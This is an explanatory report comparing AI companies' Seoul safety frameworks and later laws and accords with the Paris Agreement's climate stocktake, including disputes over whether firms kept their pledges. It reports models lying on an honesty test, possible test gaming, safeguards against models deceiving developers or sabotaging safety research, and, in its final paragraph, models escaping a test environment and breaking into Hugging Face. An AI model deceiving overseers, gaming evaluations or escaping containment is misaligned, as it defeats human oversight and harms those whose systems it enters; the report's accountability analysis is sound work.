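The second stocktake began at the same conference. Governments and others can submit evidence until 28 February 2027, the technical assessment starts in June 2027, and the stocktake is due to conclude in November 2028, according to the UNFCCC's *The second global stocktake*. That leaves governments a little over a year before their next pledges are due.

Assessors will have better data for the second stocktake than they had for the first, which finished a year before the first biennial transparency reports were due. The Antalya draft puts the total at 140 of these reports and 112 completed expert reviews. The OECD's *Preparing the ground for the second global stocktake* predicts that geopolitical tension and financial stress will make other conditions harder.

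Governments are already arguing about when the IPCC should finish its next major reports. Several vulnerable countries want them in time for the stocktake. Russia, Saudi Arabia and China object that this schedule is too compressed and could shut out scientists from developing countries, according to allAfrica's *COP31 Deadlock Persists As Countries Launch New 'Climate Reality Check'* (2026). The objection may be sincere, but a delay would leave negotiators with older evidence.

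Time was also the main complaint after the first round. The UNFCCC's *Experience and lessons learned in relation to conducting the first global stocktake* (2024) summarises submissions from governments and other organisations. Most parties said that a two-year exercise in a five-year cycle leaves too little time to act on the results, and most wanted future outcomes to stay "non-punitive". A few asked that every piece of evidence have the consensus of all parties, which would let one government veto a study it disliked.

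### What became of the shared thresholds

In May 2024 governments came close to giving AI a standard that a stocktake could measure against. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers planned to identify shared risk thresholds with companies, civil society and academics.

The ministers stated only an "ambition" to have proposals on thresholds to consider before the AI Action Summit, although the UK government announced this as an agreement to develop shared thresholds and a Computer Weekly headline described the countries as setting "red lines". The ministers did not assign an institute or working group to draft the proposals, or say who would adopt them.

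The ministers named two dangers, help with chemical or biological weapons and evasion of human oversight. The first covered help only for "non-state actors", so it excluded a model that sped up a government's weapons programme. The ministers did not list cyberattacks, which most companies' frameworks cover, or define what it would mean to "meaningfully assist" a weapon-maker. Tech Monitor noted at the time that the companies had no agreed definition either.

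Some preparatory work followed in the summer of 2024, when the OECD invited public comments on risk thresholds for advanced AI. That November, the UK's AI Safety Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, held a conference in San Francisco where developers and researchers discussed how to write safety frameworks. Governments did not adopt any thresholds as a result.

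The AI Action Summit met in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Its closing statement, which about 60 countries signed, dealt mainly with access to AI, sustainability and AI's effects on work. It contained no shared thresholds. It noted the voluntary commitments made at the earlier summits but did not assess how companies had carried them out, although the companies' frameworks had just come due.

The United States and the UK, which had both backed the Seoul plan, did not sign the statement. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security. With the two governments divided over how much attention safety should get, the plan for common thresholds had lost its most important supporters.

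India held the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026. About 90 countries and international organisations endorsed its declaration, this time including the United States, the UK and China. They agreed mostly on spreading AI's benefits, with themes such as skills, science and energy efficiency. Some companies at the summit made new voluntary promises to share statistics about how people use AI and to test models in more languages. The declaration did not include a review of the frameworks from the Seoul round.

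So neither summit's official conclusions assess the companies' frameworks, individually or collectively. One reason is that each host chooses its own agenda, and the series has no permanent secretariat to carry unfinished business to the next meeting. The UN climate talks are slow and often fail, but an item governments can't settle normally returns to the next conference's agenda. Switzerland plans to hold the next AI summit in Geneva in 2027. It could ask the signatories to account for their frameworks, but nothing in the Seoul text requires this.

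### The International AI Safety Report

The governments that met at Bletchley Park in 2023 also commissioned a scientific report. Bengio leads it with a team of around 100 experts. An advisory panel nominated by some 30 countries and several international organisations comments on the drafts. An interim edition came out before the Seoul summit, followed by full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. Two shorter updates appeared between the full editions because the evidence was changing too quickly for a yearly report.

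The International AI Safety Report reviews published research on what AI models can do, what risks they create and how well safeguards work. It has no testing programme of its own and does not recommend policies. The IPCC works in much the same way, but government delegates approve its main summaries line by line, while the AI report's writers, led by Yoshua Bengio, decide on their own text. This gives the AI report more freedom, but it also makes it easier for governments to disown the findings.

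In the Paris Agreement's global stocktake, an IPCC assessment is evidence for the first stage. Governments then compare the evidence with a goal and agree on a conclusion, as they did in Dubai when they admitted that they were off track. The International AI Safety Report is not followed by any such stages. Its 2026 edition counted twelve companies that had published or updated safety frameworks during 2025. It also discussed how little evidence there was that such measures work, but its writers had no mandate to judge whether the companies were complying. If they had concluded that the frameworks were inadequate, no meeting would have had to respond.

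The United Nations may eventually provide an equivalent of the Paris Agreement's global stocktake. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and scheduled the first two dialogues for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel reports to the dialogue, so scientific findings inform political discussion roughly as they do in the stocktake. But neither is responsible for examining companies' frameworks, and the panel is not allowed to prescribe policies or deal with military AI.

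### Outside groups that keep score

Four non-profit organisations keep the closest watch on the signatories, and they gather their evidence differently.

METR keeps a list of companies that have published a safety framework, with links to the documents, and compares their contents. The list includes companies regardless of the quality of their frameworks.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns for AI companies to be more accountable, runs the Seoul Tracker. The tracker grades every signatory on whether it has done what it promised, so it includes companies that published nothing. The group also monitors companies' websites for changes to their safety policies, which helps it catch unannounced edits.

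FLI's staff compile a file on each company for the outside reviewers who grade its index, using published documents, test results and outside research. They also send the companies an optional questionnaire. The file can therefore cover what companies do as well as what they promise. SaferAI, the organisation behind the study by Stelling and colleagues, rates only the companies' written frameworks.

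All four name companies, whereas the governments' stocktake may not name countries. The four can do this because they have no members to satisfy. For the same reason, nobody has to respond to them or send them data, and no conference has to consider their results.

Like the groups that grade AI companies, Climate Action Tracker has no mandate. But it works from the climate pledges (NDCs) and emissions inventories that governments must submit, whereas the AI groups depend largely on what each company chooses to publish. The AI groups also grade companies one by one, and even a good average grade would not show whether the remaining danger was acceptable.

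### Why tonnes add up and thresholds don't

Analysts add up climate pledges by converting each NDC into an amount of greenhouse gas and summing the amounts, though this takes a lot of modelling. Warming rises roughly in proportion to the total carbon dioxide people have emitted. The IPCC's best estimate is about 0.45 °C for every 1,000 billion tonnes. At the current rate of roughly 40 billion tonnes a year, each year's emissions add nearly 0.02 °C. Other gases complicate the calculation, and the result is a range of temperatures, which governments can still compare with their goal.

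No conversion to a common unit exists for safety frameworks. Nobody knows how the difference between Anthropic's and G42's definitions of an unskilled weapon-maker translates into deaths, so the companies' commitments can't be added together.

If every company stated the yearly chance of catastrophe that it would accept, the arithmetic would at least be possible. Suppose that all twenty signatories accepted a chance of 1 in 10,000 and that their accidents were unrelated. The combined chance would be:

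1 − (1 − 0.0001)²⁰ ≈ 0.002, or about 1 in 500 a year.

Over ten years the combined chance would be about 2%, which the public might well find too high even though each company's figure looks small. If one of the twenty accepted a yearly chance of 1 in 100 instead, the combined yearly chance would rise to about 1.2%, and that company would account for more than four-fifths of it, so the more careful companies could do almost nothing to compensate.

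The assumption that accidents at different companies are unrelated is doubtful, since the companies use similar methods and may share blind spots. Adding up each company's risk works even less well for misuse, because someone who wants help with a weapon needs only one badly guarded model. A review of AI would have to look for the weakest safeguards among the most capable models, including those of companies that never signed the commitments, such as DeepSeek.

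### What a collective review could count

A review could start with what can be counted now. Repeating the same counts every year would show whether the industry was becoming more careful as its models improved, though it would not produce a measure comparable to global temperature.

| Possible count | Source | What it would miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New frontier models that their makers judged to have reached a threshold | System cards | Models that companies use only internally |
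| How many of those models outsiders tested before release, with freedom to publish | Government institutes and independent evaluators | Whether the tests were any good |
| Hours that expert testers needed to get past each model's safeguards | Government institutes, using one method for all models | Attacks on stolen models |
| Serious incidents, including those a model caused without instructions | Companies, victims and investigators | Incidents that nobody noticed or reported |
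| Framework changes that loosened or tightened a requirement | Changelogs and outside trackers | Changes in practice under the same wording |

The third row may be the most informative because it measures protection directly. It is also feasible to measure. In December 2025, the UK's institute reported that its experts needed several hours to find a general way around one model's safeguards against biological misuse, up from minutes for a model released six months earlier. A figure for every leading model would show which has the weakest safeguards, and the first tests could cover the two dangers that ministers named in Seoul.

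The harder choice is whether to name companies. Under the Paris Agreement, governments accepted a stocktake that names no country, and there are enough countries that a collective figure hides each one's share. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so readers would quickly guess whose safeguards had failed within minutes. Even an anonymous review would therefore cause companies most of the embarrassment of being named, and those with weak safeguards would have good reason to refuse to take part.

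## Laws and later pledges that build on the Seoul commitments

EU ministers gave final approval to the AI Act on 21 May 2024, the same day the first sixteen companies made their promises in Seoul. California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws on frontier AI. These laws let each company write most of its own safety framework, much as the Paris Agreement lets each government choose its own target. But companies can't opt out of them as they can a voluntary review, and a company that ignores its framework now risks a fine.

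A law can give force to a self-set pledge by requiring someone to write one, punishing them for breaking it, or limiting what they may put in it. Climate law does some of each, much of it through national courts.

### Climate targets in national courts

Because the Paris Agreement doesn't oblige a government to achieve its NDC, enforcement depends mainly on national law. The UK's Climate Change Act of 2008, which predates the agreement, requires the government to set five-year caps on emissions, with Parliament's approval, and to publish plans for meeting them. Campaign groups persuaded the High Court in 2022 and again in 2024 that the government's plans were unlawful. In the second case, the judge found that the minister had assumed, without supporting evidence, that his policies would deliver everything expected of them. The judge held the government to the caps that Parliament had approved.

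Dutch judges went further and raised the target. The government had aimed to cut emissions by 30% between 1990 and 2020, then lowered its aim to about 20%. The campaign group Urgenda sued, and in 2019 the Supreme Court upheld an order to cut emissions by at least 25%, relying on the European Convention on Human Rights. In Germany, the Constitutional Court ruled in 2021 that the national climate law left too much of the burden to the years after 2030. Parliament responded by raising the 2030 target from 55% to 65% and moving the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045.

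Judges have found it harder to set a numerical target for a company. In 2021 a court in The Hague ordered Shell to cut the emissions linked to its business by 45% by 2030. An appeal court overturned the order in November 2024. It agreed that Shell had a duty to limit its emissions, but found no scientific agreement on the percentage by which a single company should cut them. The campaigners then appealed to the Supreme Court. A judge would face the same difficulty in setting an AI company's risk threshold.

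Climate laws also depend on continued political support. In October 2025 Kemi Badenoch, leader of the UK's Conservative Party, promised to repeal the Climate Change Act if her party won the next election.

### The International Court of Justice on governments' freedom to choose

In March 2023, at Vanuatu's urging, the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what international law requires of states on climate change. In its advisory opinion of 23 July 2025, the court unanimously rejected the argument, made by several large emitters, that the Paris Agreement left the content of an NDC to each government.

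Article 4.3 requires an NDC to reflect a party's "highest possible ambition". Those words would have no effect if a government could comply by submitting any document it liked, so the judges held that governments have only limited discretion. A government must choose its target with due diligence, which means doing what could reasonably be expected of a government in its position. The judges called this standard stringent because climate change is such a serious threat. It demands more of rich countries with large past emissions than of poor ones.

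After a government submits its NDC, due diligence also requires it to make its best efforts to achieve the target through domestic measures.

The court also found that customary international law obliges all states to prevent significant harm to the climate. The United States therefore still has this duty after leaving the Paris Agreement. A state that breaches its duties may have to change its conduct and, in some cases, pay compensation. But a country seeking compensation would have to show a sufficiently direct and certain link between the breach and the damage it suffered.

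The judges gave no formula for a country's fair share, so most governments could probably still defend their targets. But the opinion, though non-binding, gives national courts a reason to ask a government why it could not have done more. The judges could also compare the pledges with a temperature limit that governments had already accepted, whereas a court could not assess safety frameworks this way because no government has agreed on how much AI risk is tolerable.

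### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose AI on developers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Under Article 55, developers must test these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. These duties have applied since August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before then.

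The requirement for a safety framework comes from the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. Stelling and colleagues note that signatories must supply frameworks meeting specified criteria to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Under the Code's chapter on safety and security, a company undertakes to:

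- cover at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation
- define measurable thresholds and justify how it decides that a risk is acceptable
- develop, release or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable
- review its framework at least once a year, and record every change and the reason for it in a changelog
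- give the AI Office the unredacted framework and a report on each model
- bring in independent evaluators, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for cases where it can't find anyone qualified.

The company still judges how much risk is acceptable, as it does under the Seoul commitments, but a regulator can now challenge its judgment. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

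Signatories to the Code promise a "state-of-the-art" framework, so the standard should rise as better methods appear. This is the closest any of the AI texts comes to a ratchet, although the Code does not forbid a company to weaken its framework. Article 55 has no exception for what competitors do, so a company that used its competitor clause to lower its safeguards would still have to persuade the AI Office that it had dealt with the risk.

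By August 2025, nine Seoul signatories had signed at least the safety chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the EU AI Act. Meta must still obey the Act, but has to show its compliance another way.

### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes it as the first state law specifically on frontier AI safety and transparency. An analysis for the California Assembly called the bill "very light-touch" because it relied on transparency to keep developers safe and accountable. SB 53's main duties fall on companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times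 the EU's threshold, and had revenue above $500 million the previous year.

Under the text in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12*, such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's thresholds, safeguards and security, and how it manages risks from models it uses internally. The law sets no minimum for any of these, so a company can choose a very high threshold and still comply.

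The words "comply with" make the company's own promises legally binding. The state's Attorney General enforces the law and can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *California enacts AI safety transparency regulation* (2025). Stelling and colleagues caution that it is unclear what would count as a company violating its own framework. A company that promises only to "consider" a pause gives the Attorney General little to enforce, so the law may encourage companies to write vaguely. The law partly counters this by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how a company is following its framework.

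A single fine is also small for companies of this size, since the $1 million maximum is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue.

SB 53 adds deadlines to the Seoul commitments' rule on revising safety frameworks. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* (Public.law) requires companies to review their frameworks at least once a year and to publish any materially changed version, with a justification, within 30 days of the change. Neither the Seoul commitments nor SB 53 requires revisions to make a framework stronger. When Anthropic narrowed its pause pledge less than eight weeks after the law took effect, the law required only that it publish an explanation.

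SB 53 adds most in reporting. A developer must publish a report with each new frontier model. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it must also send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services and report critical safety incidents. The assessments are normally due every three months and cover models used inside the company, which system cards often miss. Companies have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

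Large developers must disclose how much outside evaluators took part in their assessments, but they don't have to use any. The requirement for outside checks is therefore roughly the same as in Seoul commitment VIII.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it, and the amended law is much closer to California's. Large developers must publish a framework and follow it. They have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

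California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would likewise have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have required annual audits. Legislators in both states thus approved a rule for holding dangerous models back, but the rule was dropped after the bills reached the governors. Under the laws that were enacted, a company has to hold a model back only if its own framework requires it.

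Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028, which California's law does not. Their value will depend on what the auditors must assess. If they check only whether a company followed its own framework, a company with a vague framework will pass easily. Judging whether the framework is good enough would require an agreed standard, comparable to the accounting rules that financial auditors apply, and nobody has written one for AI risk.

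These state laws may not last in their present form. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order aimed at blocking state regulation of AI, which he said would otherwise become a patchwork. According to *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law would instead codify recent and pending state laws, an approach the company calls "reverse federalism". Congress has not agreed on any such law.

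The table shows what each law adds to the Seoul text.

| Law | Main additions | Ratchet, reporting rule or outside check? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yearly review, reports to the AI Office, independent evaluators in many cases, testing by the Commission | Reporting rule and outside check; a weak ratchet through the "state-of-the-art" standard |
| California's SB 53 | Yearly review, reasons for changes within 30 days, reports on models and incidents | Reporting rule |
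| New York's RAISE Act | Incident reports within 72 hours, a supervising office | Reporting rule |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual independent audits from 2028 | Outside check |

### The signatories these laws miss

The laws apply to companies based on their models, markets and revenue, whether or not they signed the Seoul commitments. Developers don't always publish how much computing power they used, so identifying the covered signatories takes some guesswork. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI are the clearest cases. Mistral AI is more likely to fall under the EU's rules than the American ones. Zhipu and MiniMax could also fall under the EU's rules if they offer a large enough model in Europe, but neither is an obvious target for the American state laws.

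The safety duties probably don't reach Inflection AI, Magic, 01.AI, Naver, Samsung, G42 or the Technology Innovation Institute, none of which is known to have trained a model that clearly meets the conditions. Inflection lost most of its staff to Microsoft in 2024, and 01.AI has moved away from training very large models. Cohere and IBM signed the EU Code, but its safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and neither company is known to have one. It is less clear whether the duties reach Nvidia.

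For most of these companies the gap is probably harmless, because their models trail the leaders. The Seoul commitments' definition of frontier AI has a similar limit. But computing power is an imperfect guide to danger. As training methods improve, a company could build a dangerous model while staying below both 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ calculations, and its Seoul framework might then be the only public promise covering that model.

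### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six Seoul signatories made a new pledge. Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's preferred term for AI. KSL reported that the text runs to 308 words. The companies agreed that each developer of frontier models should have four layers of control:

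1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that does the same.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The external auditor and the board committee go beyond the Seoul text, which requires neither. They would address the weakness in governance that Stelling and colleagues found. But the auditor would check only whether the controls were "operating as intended", and the company decides how they should operate. The accord does not require anyone to publish the auditor's findings.

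The accord also has no equivalent of the most important Seoul promise, to hold back a dangerous model. The extensive passages in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, which make up most of the document, contain no such undertaking, no thresholds and no mention of Seoul. The six companies have not withdrawn their Seoul promises by signing, but a company could put all four layers in place and still release a model whose risks it could not control.

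In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated security agreements with companies objected that the accord's signatories only "believe" that each company "should" adopt the controls. The official found the word "will" only in a promise to meet regularly and set standards. The text is slightly stronger than this suggests, since the signatories also declare that their companies "are committed to doing this", but the accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced any means of enforcing it.

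Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, told the Associated Press that the accord was also less specific than the voluntary commitments companies had made under President Biden, which included guidelines for tests and transparency reports. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, warned that companies could put undue pressure on the evaluators they hire.

The accord has since gained a kind of review. On 4 October, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. At first it had no stated role in enforcing the pledge, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* By mid-October it was telling AI companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

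In December the force set deadlines. Citing the news site Semafor, LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that companies must have their internal teams and outside evaluators in place by 31 December 2026, and their internal controls and board committees by 31 January 2027. Semafor called these deadlines binding, but it is unclear what would happen to a company that missed one.

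Unlike the Seoul commitments, the accord now has deadlines and an official body that sets them, but these cover only American companies and are at the discretion of one government. The public may learn little from the process. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that the government kept its rules for frontier models private after an earlier White House meeting with AI companies in August, and that smaller developers resented the secrecy.

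### The Dumfries House Principles

The Dumfries House Principles, published on 4 December 2026, ask even less of companies. King Charles III had gathered AI executives at Dumfries House in Scotland that September, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, then arranged confidential talks. Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon helped draft the text, according to Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026). The Seoul commitments cover all six.

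The ten principles concern AI's place in society as much as its dangers. Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026) lists them all. They include a description of AI as vital to human progress, a recommendation of caution with the most advanced models, and calls for AI that is open, honest and safe by design and for a fair division of its benefits and costs. They also reserve for humans any decision to kill or convict someone, or to deny them care or liberty. The Seoul text has nothing as direct about such decisions.

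A passage on absolute limits is the closest the document comes to thresholds. The limits would cover biological weapons, AI that copies itself without human help, and attacks on critical systems. This list is more specific than the one ministers agreed in Seoul, and it adds cyberattacks. But according to Freedom Bunker's summary, the limits "should require international agreement", which leaves the next step to governments. The document says a company that builds dangerous capabilities without safeguards should be held accountable, but it doesn't specify to whom. None of the ten principles in Infobae's list refers to the Seoul commitments or contains a promise to stop developing or releasing a model.

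It is also unclear how far the companies have committed themselves. LaCasse calls them signatories, but Freedom Bunker and Newsit's *Βασιλιάς Κάρολος* report that they signed no formal document. Royal sources said the companies had shown voluntary support by helping with the draft and attending the launch. According to the launch statement in IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026), the aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system", and the principles have no reporting requirement or scheduled review.

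Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who leads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, welcomed the principles but told the BBC that companies could no longer be left to decide alone what happens. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to go further and use the UK's presidency of the G20 group of major economies to negotiate a global agreement on AI, which leaders would ratify in Manchester in November 2027, according to WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*.

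## How well the commitments have been kept

Twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories have published a safety framework, but critics accuse several of them of releasing models in ways their own frameworks ruled out. The companies usually reply that the critics have misread the frameworks. In 2026 OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks led the company to delay a model and restrict who could use the model's strongest abilities, but most of that year's pauses in AI development followed accidents.

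### Which signatories published a framework

The signatories promised to publish their safety frameworks by the AI Action Summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. An early version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of these documents, listed finished frameworks from ten companies and a draft from xAI. Nvidia, one of the four companies that joined the commitments late, published its framework soon after. METR (2025) counted twelve frameworks that March, and METR still listed twelve in December.

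The number does not seem to have changed since. Another METR page still gave twelve in June 2026, but it also listed an outdated version of Anthropic's policy, so the count may have been old. FLI, which gathered evidence until 3 June 2026, found no framework from Mistral AI or from Zhipu, now called Z.ai. For the other six companies without a framework, the table relies on METR's December list.

| Signatory | Framework by 10 February 2025? | Latest known position |
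| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Yes | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Second version, April 2025; revision promised in August 2026 |
| Google | Yes | Third version, September 2025 |
| Meta | Yes | Second version, by June 2026 |
| Microsoft | Yes | No update listed by December 2025 |
| Amazon | Yes | No update listed by December 2025 |
| Cohere | Yes | No update listed by December 2025 |
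| G42 | Yes | No update listed by December 2025 |
| Naver | Yes | No update listed by December 2025 |
| Magic | Yes | No update listed by December 2025 |
| xAI | Draft only | Full version, August 2025 |
| Nvidia | No | Published by March 2025 |
| IBM | No | Summary of its existing AI governance |
| Samsung Electronics | No | Framework for AI that runs on its devices |
| Mistral AI | No | None by June 2026 |
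| Zhipu (Z.ai) | No | None by June 2026 |
| Inflection AI | No | None by December 2025 |
| MiniMax | No | None by December 2025 |
| 01.AI | No | None by December 2025 |
| Technology Innovation Institute | No | None by December 2025 |

Nine of the eleven American signatories have a framework, but none of the three Chinese signatories does. Z.ai told FLI's researchers about some of its safety work but leaves the largest dangers to government guidance, an approach that FLI's reviewers called "complete passivity". Mistral may have given the EU's AI Office a framework under the Code of Practice, which does not require companies to publish their frameworks in full.

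Publishing a document did not always fulfil the promise. Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025) judged that ten of the original sixteen signatories had fallen short on at least one part of it. Meta and xAI were among the ten, although both had published documents. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B−, and six companies received an F. The group set its own grading standard, so another grader might have given higher grades, but the choice of standard matters less for companies with no framework, because there was little to grade.

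### Late climate pledges

Governments did much worse than companies at first. Their 2025 climate pledges (NDCs) were due on the same day as the companies' safety frameworks. The Paris Agreement's compliance committee later opened cases against 171 parties over missing pledges, so at most 24 of the 195 parties filed on time.

Hindustan Times' *UN says updated NDCs show progression* (2025) gives the number of governments that had filed pledges by the end of September 2025. allAfrica's *Global Emissions Could Fall 12 Percent By 2035 Under Current Climate Pledges* (2025) gives the number by 9 November, the eve of that year's climate conference. The August 2026 figure comes from The Tribune's *Climate pledges put world off track* (2026), and the latest figure comes from the draft that governments rejected in Antalya.

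| Date | Parties with a new NDC | Share of parties | Signatories with a finished framework |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 February 2025 | At most 24 | 12% | 10 (50%) |
| 30 September 2025 | 64 | 33% | 12 (60%) |
| 9 November 2025 | 113 | 58% | 12 (60%) |
| 31 August 2026 | 154 | 79% | 12 (60%) at the last count |
| 18 November 2026 | 167 | 86% | 12 (60%) at the last count |

These figures slightly overstate governments' record, because the European Union's single pledge counts for the bloc and for each of its 27 members. The 154 parties counted as of August 2026 had submitted only 127 documents.

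Dawn's *World far off track to meet climate goals, says UN* reported in October 2025 that the UN could not give a robust global estimate because so many countries were late in filing their pledges. UN officials had to make a rough calculation using targets that China and the EU had announced but not yet submitted.

Governments kept filing climate pledges after the deadline, while the number of AI companies with a safety framework has been flat since March 2025. Governments with overdue pledges received letters from the Paris Agreement's compliance committee, and the UN published a new count of pledges before each annual conference. The eight companies without a framework have had no comparable reminder. Some may also think the commitments don't apply to them because their models trail the leading ones.

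The United States submitted its NDC in December 2024, ahead of the deadline, and then left the treaty. The submitted pledges were also weak as a group. According to The Straits Times' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026), global emissions would fall by 6% between 2019 and 2035 if all 154 parties carried out their plans, or by 9% with the conditional parts included, whereas limiting warming to 1.5 °C requires a cut of about 60%. Most governments' earlier pledges run to 2030, so nobody can make a final judgment on whether they kept them until the inventories for that year are available, around 2032.

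### Models that critics say broke the rules

AI companies' promises fall due much sooner, because each new model tests the framework. FLI's survey of the companies suggests that several had not fully implemented their frameworks by June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline. Anthropic and Meta reported that they had fully implemented most of the policies and safeguards in theirs, while FLI listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress.

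The case against xAI is the easiest to judge because the company set itself a numerical limit. Its draft framework of February 2025 was largely placeholders, according to Gallagher's Midas Project article, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. xAI promised a revised version within three months and took six. The final framework, published in August 2025, barred the company from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, which tests whether a model will state things it does not believe when pressured to.

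A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. The company said the threshold did not apply to coding models. Gallagher replied that coding models often act on their own, so losing control of one is arguably a greater danger. xAI's next contested model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just under the limit. xAI may have made its models more honest, or it may have trained this one to do well on the test. Either way, readers could compare the score with the limit themselves, which they can't do with most companies' thresholds.

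The disputes over Google concern when it tests its models and reports the results. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card and published a short one about three weeks later. Google said it had delayed the card because the first release was experimental, although the public could already use the model. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul promises. Google replied that it was keeping them and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute), had examined its models.

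The parliamentarians had a good case that Google had ignored the spirit of the commitments, but a weaker case that it had violated the text. The Seoul signatories promised transparency but set no deadline for each model, so a three-week delay may have broken only industry custom.

A second dispute began on 12 February 2026, when Google updated Deep Think, a mode that gives its Gemini 3 model more time to reason. Its score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, rose to 84.6%, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework requires new risk tests after "a material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked for them, a Google spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing tests applied. The spokesperson later said that Google had also run further tests and had concluded from them that the release was safe.

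Gemini 3.1 Pro followed on 19 February, and Google published a separate model card for it. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this newer model, which would mean that the public used it for seven days while Google pointed to tests of its predecessor. Google has not confirmed this. But a score that more than doubles looks like a material increase, whichever model produced it, and the public could not see the extra tests.

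OpenAI's dispute was over GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software that it released in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High for cyberattacks. In the system card, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but was "activating the associated safeguards". At this level, its framework calls for protection against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had released the model without this protection.

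*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI's defence. The company said the wording of its framework was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require the protection only when a model combined strong cyber abilities with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods). It said its tests and its Safety Advisory Group had found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. But OpenAI also conceded that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing long tasks alone.

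OpenAI disclosed the exception when it released the model, but it announced its narrower reading in the same document in which it relied on that reading. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the campaign group Encode, thought the original wording was perfectly clear. Since SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, the complaint could have become the law's first test. The office of California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

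Five months later OpenAI's models did work on their own for days. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model escaped from a closed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Experts interviewed by Nolan (2026) thought the models had met OpenAI's definition of Critical, the level at which the company had promised to halt development.

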